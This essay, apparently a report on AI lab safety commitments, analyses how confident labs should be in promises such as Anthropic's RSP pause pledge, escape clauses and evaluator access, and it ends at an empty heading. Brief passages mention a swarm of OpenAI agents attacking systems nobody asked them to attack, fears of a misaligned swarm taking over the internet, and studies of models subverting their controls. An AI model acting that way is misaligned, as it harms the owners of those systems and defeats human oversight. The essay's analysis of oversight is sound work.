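# How confident AI labs should be in the safety commitments they make public

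## What AI labs promise, and how likely a promise is to be kept

AI safety commitments are public statements by the companies that build the most capable AI models ("labs") about how they will limit the dangers of their work. A lab may announce that it will have a protection in place by a certain date, add safeguards or stop when a model reaches a certain level of ability, or publish a report with each release. The best-known commitments come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At first, no law required most of these commitments, and the labs could rewrite them. Some have since shaped the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, describes the labs' safety policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

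A lab that promises everything safety calls for will probably break some of its promises, but it won't promise much if it limits itself to what it is certain it can do. It therefore has to decide how confident it should be in a commitment before publishing it.

### Kinds of commitment

The simplest kind of promise is to deliver a specific piece of work by a specific date. Anthropic added two of these on October 19, 2026 to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that the company grades itself on. The first is to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside labs. The second is to publish, by January 15, 2027, either a proposal for governing the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. The second goal is very hard to fail because an explanation is enough to meet it.

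An if-then commitment depends on an event instead of a date. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the lab will delay the model if they are not. His main example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction. The lab could release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and could store its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A lab that could meet neither condition should not even keep the model. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

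OpenAI acted on a commitment of this kind in August 2026. Its safety policy has a "Critical" level for hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold.

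Other commitments are standing practices, which a lab has to repeat indefinitely and could still break after keeping them many times. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a "sabotage risk report" for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, assessing the danger that the model itself might act harmfully. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

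Labs also pledge resources. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assign "sufficient resources" to their safety commitments. Because they gave no figure, an outsider would struggle to show that any of them had fallen short. OpenAI made a more exact pledge in July 2023, when it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years.

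Any of these promises can be unilateral, meaning that the lab will keep it whatever its competitors do. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun to receive this access by October 15. Other measures would burden a lab heavily and achieve little unless the other labs joined in. For these, AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks labs' safety practices, recommends a conditional promise, in which the lab commits to act once it has assurance that all the other frontier labs will too, and explains what would count as assurance.

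### The main texts

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed with the White House on eight voluntary practices. They would have people attack their models to find weaknesses before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, encourage outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. Most of these commitments have no deadline or numerical target.

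The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (May 2024) went further. The sixteen companies affirmed the same eight practices, and each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. They also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they gave their reasons in public.

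A newer pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dates from September 29, 2026, and was signed by leaders of six companies. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that it recommends internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The signatories had already adopted several of these practices, so they could be more confident of keeping those parts of the pledge.

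The more detailed commitments sit in the labs' own safety frameworks:

- **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)** dates from September 2023. It introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, from July, as current. That version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company expects to achieve alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.
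- **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework** dates from December 2023. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds: "High" for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" for one that could open new routes. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again.
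- **Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework** dates from May 2024 and uses "Critical Capability Levels" as its thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) added a further set, "Tracked Capability Levels", in an April 2026 update. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement, but objected that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

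### Forecasts, goals and promises

A forecast is what a lab thinks will happen, a goal is what it will try to bring about, and a promise is something it gives other people grounds to rely on. A lab was mistaken if its forecast fails and has fallen short if it misses a goal, but people have a right to complain of a breach only if it breaks a promise.

Anthropic's Roadmap contains a forecast, a goal and a promise. The forecast is that Anthropic's systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams by early 2027. The goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. The promise is to keep the company's protections against weapons misuse at least as rigorous as they are today. Anthropic limits the promise to rigour and does not guarantee how well the protections will work against future attackers.

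Readers sometimes find it hard to tell a lab's plans and goals from its commitments. AI Lab Watch urges labs to explain their plans but keep them distinct from binding commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the Roadmap's "public goals" are not commitments and that the policy's supposed commitments are not really commitments either.

An action already taken is also different from a promise. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause doesn't by itself oblige the company to do the same next time.

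### Putting a number on a promise

A promise's confidence level is the probability that the lab will keep it, as judged when the lab makes the promise. Suppose a lab is building a safeguard and its best (median) estimate is that it will finish in six months, meaning the lab thinks it is as likely to finish before then as after.

Projects more often run very late than very early, so a symmetrical bell curve fits poorly. A common alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of that logarithm is 0.5, the lab has roughly a two-in-three chance of finishing between 3.6 and 9.9 months. For a given confidence level, it should announce a date 6 × e^(0.5z) months away, where z is the number of standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. The value of z is 0 for 50% confidence, 0.84 for 80%, 1.28 for 90%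 and 1.64 for 95%.

| Date the lab promises | Confidence level | Chance of missing the date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 9.1 months | 80% | 1 in 5 |
| 11.4 months | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 13.7 months | 95% | 1 in 20 |

A lab that announces its median estimate will break its promise half the time. If it announces 11.4 months, a more pessimistic estimate, it would keep its promise even if things went fairly badly. Each further percentage point of confidence requires more added time as confidence rises. Adding 3.1 months to the median estimate raises confidence from 50% to 80%, while going from 90% to 95% takes another 2.3 months.

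These figures assume that the lab's estimate is accurate. If the lab is too optimistic and the true median is eight months, it has about a 76% chance of meeting the "90%" date of 11.4 months and about a 28% chance of meeting the six-month date. Making more promises also lowers the chance of keeping them all. A lab that makes ten independent promises at 90% confidence each has about a 35% chance of keeping every one. Real promises are seldom independent, since one budget cut or one rival's launch could cause a lab to break several at once.

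### Three ways to fail

The table covers only whether the lab can finish in time. A lab can also break a promise because it no longer wants to keep it or no longer thinks keeping it would be wise.

The familiar reason a lab breaks a promise is that it is unable to keep it. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy called for safety tests with a buffer covering a sixfold scale-up of its models. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that it could not predict such buffers with confidence using its techniques.

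A lab can also delay planned work because its priorities change. Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase of a study of extreme security measures, such as isolated networks, by May 15, 2026. On May 5 it postponed the deadline to September 30 because it wanted the resources for a different security goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that by the new deadline it had "broadly achieved" the substance of this phase, though it had neglected the corresponding physical controls "in favor of other work".

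Sometimes a lab also drops a plan because it comes to think the work is useless. Anthropic set a goal of regularly checking a sample of its training data against the constitution it writes for its Claude models. It tried this, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely.

When a lab postpones work it promised, outsiders will often struggle to tell whether its priorities have changed or it has lost interest in the commitment. Anthropic's stated reason for the May postponement was that the other work would do more for safety. That may well be right, but a lab that had lost interest could give the same reason.

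An illustrative lab might have a 0.9 chance of being able to deliver, a 0.8 chance of still wanting to if it can, and a 0.85 chance of still thinking it wise if both of those hold. The chance that it keeps the promise is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 0.61. Even if a later deadline raised the chance of being able to deliver to 0.99, the overall chance would reach only 0.67. The extra time would also give competitors, managers and new evidence longer to change the lab's mind. To reach 0.9 overall, the lab would need each of the three probabilities to be about 0.97.

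### Two directions of pessimism

Advice to "be pessimistic" is ambiguous, because pessimism about delivery leads a lab to promise less or set later deadlines, while pessimism about danger leads it to act earlier. Karnofsky recommends the second kind of pessimism when he suggests that if-then commitments include a buffer, so that a lab brings in safeguards when tests suggest a dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present. OpenAI did much the same with Astra, tightening its controls more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

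A danger can arrive before the safeguard against it is ready, even when a lab's best estimates leave six months to spare. Suppose the lab with the six-month safeguard has a best estimate of twelve months for the danger's arrival, with the same spread of 0.5. There is a one-in-ten chance that the danger arrives within 6.3 months, and the lab can be 90% sure of having the safeguard only by 11.4 months. If the two timings are independent, the danger comes first about one time in six.

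If a safeguard might not be ready in time, a lab can promise to hold the model back until it is. The lab is nearly always able to do this, but it is much less certain that it would still want to with a competitor close behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slowing down but calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

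There are three main views of which safety commitments a lab should make public. The first is that it should promise whatever safety requires, as Anthropic did in its original *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) when it committed to pause if its safeguards were not ready. The second is that it should publish goals that are "ambitious, yet achievable", a phrase from version 3.0 of the RSP (2026), and accept that it will miss some of them. The third and most cautious is that it should promise only what it is nearly sure to do, so that others can safely rely on its word.

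## The view that labs should promise whatever safety requires

On the first view, a lab should work out what would make a model of a given ability acceptably safe and promise to do that, even if it doesn't yet know how. The odds of success should affect how it plans the work and how much it spends, but not what it promises. People already hold airlines to something like this standard. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, a former technology policy director at the US Department of Homeland Security, pointed out that we do not tolerate commercial airline crashes but do tolerate significant failures from AI.

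### The case for a hard promise

A promise does the most good when it changes what the lab does. Suppose a lab is 95% likely to publish a certain report anyway, and promising it raises the chance to 99%, a gain of four percentage points. Suppose also that a costly safeguard has a 20% chance of being ready in time if the lab says nothing and a 50% chance if it promises. The lab is as likely to break this promise as to keep it, but promising adds thirty points to the chance of something that matters more. A lab that promised only what was convenient would have an excellent record but would hardly change its behaviour. This calculation leaves out the people who planned around the lab's promise, and they might prefer the promise more likely to be kept.

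Labs can also improve by copying one another, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In hiring, he says, Anthropic's recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in that practice. But the most careful lab may still not be careful enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, and adds that Anthropic is at the same time drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence. A standard derived from the risk would at least show how far the best lab still had to go.

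A hard promise also works as a forcing function, a rule that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. Suppose a new model would earn a lab $500 million a month, and the lab has promised not to release it until a safeguard is ready. Each month of delay costs the lab $500 million, so managers will readily spend $50 million to finish the safeguard a month sooner. If the safeguard were only a goal, finishing late would embarrass them somewhat, and they might spend the $50 million on something else. But the same $500 million also gives managers a reason to conclude that a model falls just short of the threshold where the promise applies. GovAI notes that Anthropic cited this incentive when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

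The last argument is about what happens if the safeguard is late and the lab does stop. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and could have spurred others to act. It doubts that a report in which a lab called the risk unacceptable but still justified releasing the model would get the same reaction.

A pause is a credible signal because a lab loses ground by pausing. Suppose that it loses 10 units, and gains 8 if the pause persuades governments to restrain everyone. A lab that privately thinks the danger is small would lose 2 units overall, so it carries on. A lab that thinks the danger is large also counts the harm it avoids by holding back its own model, worth, say, 3 units. It comes out 1 unit ahead, so it pauses. Outsiders who see a pause can therefore infer that the lab is worried. They can infer much less from a written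 warning, since a lab gives up almost nothing by publishing one, so either lab might do it.

Some critics do doubt a lab's sincerity when it warns of danger without giving anything up. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). After the heads of the leading labs endorsed slower development that September, the former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A pause would answer both men better than another essay could, unless the lab had little to lose, for instance because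 it was far ahead or was waiting for new chips anyway.

### How the first Responsible Scaling Policy worked

Anthropic's RSP was the first safety framework of its kind, and GovAI counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. From September 2023 until February 2026, the RSP followed this view. Anthropic described a danger, the safeguards that would make the danger acceptable, and what it would do if those safeguards were missing.

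Anthropic defined the dangers as capability thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level ...". As Anthropic trained more powerful models, it tested them for signs of these abilities.

When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards. The ASL-3 safeguards included automatic filters to block dangerous requests and answers, limits on who could use the model, and security controls to protect its weights. If a model could do the entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

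The second version of the policy, from October 2024, set out what Anthropic would do if the safeguards were late. It could use temporary measures if they gave the same assurance. Otherwise, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. If the missing safeguard was security, it would also stop training any model of equal or greater ability until the security was good enough.

Anthropic described the whole policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards could keep the risk acceptable. People still disagree about how strongly this committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards fell short. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, calls the commitment "implied", while GovAI notes that others argue it was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

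Anthropic's commitment was vaguer for more dangerous models. The company described its ASL-3 standards in some detail and met them in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 with those protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. According to GovAI, it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. The ASL-4 security standard corresponded to a level, devised by the think tank RAND, that would protect a model's weights from theft by governments. Anthropic had therefore promised to pause unless it met standards it had not finished writing, and it could hardly have estimated its chances of meeting them. It dropped the implied pause in February 2026, arguing that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them.

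### Why a promise to pause is hard to believe

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if its maker will want to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a well-known example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government does not want people to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. The announcement is sincere, but people see that once they have built there, the government will prefer building defences to letting the houses flood. So they build anyway, and the government pays for the defences.

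A lab's promise to pause can fail in the same way:

1. The lab promises to stop if its safeguards are late. It gains straight away, because the promise attracts staff and reassures customers and officials.
2. Two years later, a model crosses the threshold and the safeguards are late. The lab has already had most of the benefit of its promise and now faces the cost.
3. Its rivals have not stopped. If it pauses, it loses ground to them, and the world is only slightly safer because their models are just as dangerous.
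4. The lab compares that loss with the cost of breaking its word. If breaking its word is cheaper, it carries on.
5. Outsiders could see all of this at the start, so they never fully believed the promise. Rivals did not slow down in response to it, and the lab's own managers did not plan for a pause.

With the earlier numbers, the lab loses 10 units by pausing and avoids harm worth 3, so it is 7 worse off if nobody else responds. It will then break its promise if it would lose only 4 in reputation by doing so. It would keep the promise if the penalty were more than 7, perhaps because of a law or contract. It would also keep it if the pause had a good enough chance of moving others to act, which would be worth 8. With a penalty of 4, that chance has to exceed three in eight. A pause's value as a warning could therefore help make the promise believable, but only if the lab expects governments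 or rivals to listen.

Even a lab that cared only about the world's safety might break the promise if it thought that stopping alone would do no good. Anthropic took roughly this position in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, a report on how much AI was already speeding up its own development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company conceded that one lab could pause more easily than many, but said that doing so would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

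GovAI was less worried than some about the removal of Anthropic's original pledge to pause, partly because it had already thought Anthropic unlikely to do so. The policy had little to enforce it. It required Anthropic to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee compliance, but the officer worked for the company that stood to lose by pausing. The pledge did put Anthropic's reputation at greater risk, since releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. GovAI evidently thought this risk would not have outweighed the loss of months in a close race, though that can only be a guess.

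### Promises that depend on rivals

The usual fix is to make the promise conditional on the other leading labs pausing too. If they all pause at once, each loses much less ground, perhaps 2 units instead of 10, and the world avoids much more harm, which is worth perhaps 8 units to each lab. Each lab is then 6 units better off for pausing, so it will still want to keep its promise when the time comes, even if there is no penalty for breaking it.

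A lab can write the condition in two ways. It can start with strict safeguards and reserve the right to loosen them if a rival goes ahead without any, which is an escape clause. Or it can start with weaker safeguards and promise to tighten them if its rivals do the same. If every lab has an escape clause, they all stay strict until one drops its safeguards, whereas if every lab is waiting for the others to tighten theirs, they all stay lax. GovAI observes that Anthropic moved from the first approach to the second in 2026, and now starts with weaker safeguards that it will strengthen only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

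The escape clause goes back to the proposal that gave the RSP its name, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which METR, then called ARC Evals, posted in September 2023. METR worried that careful labs would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and suggested that a lab might keep scaling up its models if it judged the risk from other developers unacceptably high. The lab would first have to exhaust other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

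Anthropic's first RSP, published that same month, had a narrower clause. According to GovAI, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Ordinary competition would have fallen far short of this test.

The second version, in October 2024, made the clause much broader. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. The other developer no longer had to be malicious, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. Anthropic said it would invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation if it lowered its safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have taken the promise to pause as binding.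 GovAI faults Anthropic for failing to correct them.

The clause in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is harder to use than Anthropic's. Anthropic needed only to see a rival on the verge of a threshold, whereas OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but it must publicly admit the change and remain more protective than the rival. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that last condition with weak ones.

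Google DeepMind has the loosest wording of the three. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, it described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not name an event that would release it from the protocols, or promise to announce when it was using the exemption. Outsiders could therefore struggle to tell whether it had used the exemption or fallen behind in adopting the protocols.

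### What an escape clause changes

An escape clause makes a promise easier to keep, but it may not make the model any safer. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a lab's safeguards will be late when a model crosses a threshold, and that if they are late, there is a 70% chance that a rival is already going ahead without equivalent protections. The lab would pause unless it had such a rival.

| | Unconditional promise | Promise with a broad escape clause |
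|---|---|---|
| Safeguards ready | 60%, kept | 60%, kept |
| Safeguards late, no reckless rival, lab pauses | 12%, kept | 12%, kept |
| Safeguards late, reckless rival, lab carries on | 28%, broken | 28%, kept |
| Confidence level | 72% | 100% |
| Chance that the model runs without the safeguards | 28% | 28% |

The escape clause has raised the confidence level from 72% to 100% by redefining what counts as keeping the promise. The lab and its model behave identically in both columns. A lab that includes such a clause should therefore state both the chance that it will keep the promise as written and the chance that the safeguard will be in place. If it gives only the first, readers will tend to mistake it for the second.

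A well-designed clause might still deter rivals, because a company that skips its safeguards knows it will free its competitor to speed up as well. If that lowered the chance of a reckless rival from 70% to 50%, the chance that the lab ran its model without the safeguards would fall from 28% to 20%. The deterrent is weak, though, against a rival that is behind and cares little about what the leader does.

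The conditions on using the clause may matter more. METR's proposal would have required a lab to declare its own scaling unsafe. Such an announcement would alarm customers and regulators, so the lab would think hard before making it. Like a pause, though to a lesser degree, it would warn others of the danger while harming the lab itself. The 2024 RSP required less, and Google DeepMind's text required no such declaration. In every version, the lab also judges for itself whether its rival's protections are equivalent, when it has a strong incentive to find that they are not.

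A promise that depends on other labs joining has a different weakness, because its condition may never be met. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's June 2026 support for a pause applied only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions. If this meant five labs, each with an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about one time in three. Anthropic acknowledged that the labs would also need some way to check that the others had slowed down.

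### The pledges of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei divided his proposals along these lines. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. By "pacing" he did not mean halting training, but giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have done so.

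His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to only the first, which was to give outside evaluators employee-like access so they could check whether the company was following its safety practices and keeping its commitments. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. The third step was an agreement with authoritarian governments.

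The division fits the time-consistency problem closely. Letting evaluators in takes some effort and reduces a lab's privacy, but the lab loses little ground, so it will probably still want to keep the promise later. If it slowed down alone, it could lose the lead. Amodei also said that democratic countries could slow down together by no more than their lead over China, which works like an escape clause for a whole country. If American labs were six months ahead, they could agree to lose at most six months.

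The evaluators could also make later promises more believable. Amodei calls them the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have a regulator's powers behind them, evaluators invited by the lab can report a breach but can't punish it.

According to Berkowitz, the other labs responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chair, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of the three named a measure or a date in these remarks, so it is hard to say what would count as going back on them. ABC News reported that Altman went further on evaluators, calling the proposal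 a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would follow suit. He added that the company did not need to wait for legislation before addressing AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had argued in June that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI.

On September 29 the labs made a weaker version of the evaluator pledge in the White House Accord. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems behave as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's xAI among the signatories. An auditor could have far less access than an employee, so a lab could honour the Accord and still fall well short of Amodei's proposal.

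Anthropic took thirty-three days to start giving METR's team the promised access. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. The first substantial result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose these removals and did so. Readers can therefore see how much is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what the removed evidence showed.

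OpenAI took about nine weeks, announcing pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo would send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the team may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

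Critics compared this with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups and thought the pilots plausibly satisfied the Accord but fell short of Altman's pledge.

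That judgment seems right for November. But Altman had set no deadline, and OpenAI calls the pilots a first phase, so it could still keep its word. He made the pledge on the same day as Amodei's essay, more than two months before OpenAI announced any terms with evaluators. If he had promised "outside assessors on agreed projects by the end of November", OpenAI would have kept the promise early, though it might have felt less pressure to offer anything more.

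Anthropic delayed training before it had promised to pace itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the delay is the kind of signal Sacks had demanded, one that requires a real sacrifice. A sceptic could reply that the company in the lead sacrifices less by delaying. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had argued in September that Anthropic was winning the race, and questioned whether the industry should police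 itself at all.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. The company can keep this promise without anyone's help and without giving up much, so it should be highly confident that it will. Two weeks is also far less than Amodei's own account of the danger seems to call for, and he presents the rule as only a small first step towards a speed limit.

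A trace of the old pause pledge survives in the same November essay, where Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise makes no exception for what rivals do, so it is stricter on paper than the 2024 policy. But it has no capability threshold, test or required safeguard. It depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so an outsider could not show that they had broken it.

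## The view that labs should set ambitious but achievable goals

Holden Karnofsky helped invent if-then commitments, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic full time to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy. He came to think the company had chosen its targets wrongly, by promising whatever would make each danger acceptably small with little regard for whether it could deliver. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay he posted when Anthropic released its new policy, he argued that a lab should publish goals that are hard but within reach, and should feel free to change them when they stop making sense.

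### Karnofsky's case

Karnofsky's best example of a goal that worked is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The ASL-3 standard called for strong protection against jailbreaks that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Engineers had to build filters into Anthropic's products and keep the filters' running costs low. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless questions the filters had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partner companies offering the models ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and they didn't all agree about what was dangerous. It helped that everyone knew the leadership had publicly declared the goal. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak today without something like the RSP, though he is unsure that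 the result was worth the effort.

Security went less well. Some staff thought that ASL-3 security meant stopping even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees. On that reading, he says, Anthropic could probably have met the standard without limiting how fast data can leave its systems, one of the measures it worked on hardest. He worries that the company concentrated on a few such measures and neglected many small, dull ones that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

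When staff turned to ASL-4, the urgency disappeared. People understood the higher standards to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in the next two years or so without drastically slowing AI development. Staff could try long shots, or they could make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement came late. They were also under enormous pressure to conclude that no model had crossed the threshold, because the opposite finding would have committed Anthropic to a pause. Karnofsky doesn't think they made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself.

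He concluded from this that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. He suggests that a runner will finish a 5K faster by trying for a personal record than a world record. Suppose that full effort raises the chance of meeting an easy target from 95% to 99%, a hard one from 40% to 75%, and a nearly impossible one from 1% to 3%. Effort helps most with the hard target, so managers have the most reason to direct it there.

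A goal also has to be worth reaching, and in AI, one that seems worthwhile now may not be a year later. Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder for a lab to do the wrong thing if it has foreseen events correctly, but harder to do the right thing if it hasn't. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may also satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose, or turn against safety rules in general. So the less confident a lab is that a commitment will still be right when it falls due, the more reluctant the lab should be to make it rigid.

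Suppose a lab can either make a binding promise to adopt a safeguard or set the safeguard as a goal it may revise. If the safeguard still makes sense when it falls due, say the promise does 5 units of good, because it stops the lab from backing out, and the goal does 3. If the safeguard has turned out to be a mistake, the promise does 10 units of harm and the goal only 1, since the lab can drop it. The promise is then the better choice only if the lab is more than about 82% sure that the safeguard will still make sense. Someone who expects the lab to back out of any goal it can revise might value the goal at 1 unit instead of 3, which lowers the threshold to about 69%. Much of the disagreement over Anthropic's policy comes from this difference in how far people trust the lab to keep goals it can revise.

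People also disagree about whether small improvements are worth much. Karnofsky wants labs to reduce risk as much as they can for each unit of harm to their business, and he expects many partial measures to help. He rejects the view that disaster is almost certain unless the world adopts dramatically better safety measures than anyone now plans. People who hold that view see little value in a lab merely improving on its own past performance.

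He also regrets how people came to see the first policy. He had expected Anthropic to revise it repeatedly, and writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious version if he had known that many would treat any loosening as dishonourable. How confident a lab needs to be therefore depends partly on its audience. A 60% chance of meeting a goal is enough if people will accept an honest revision, but the lab needs to be much surer if they will call every change a betrayal.

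### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

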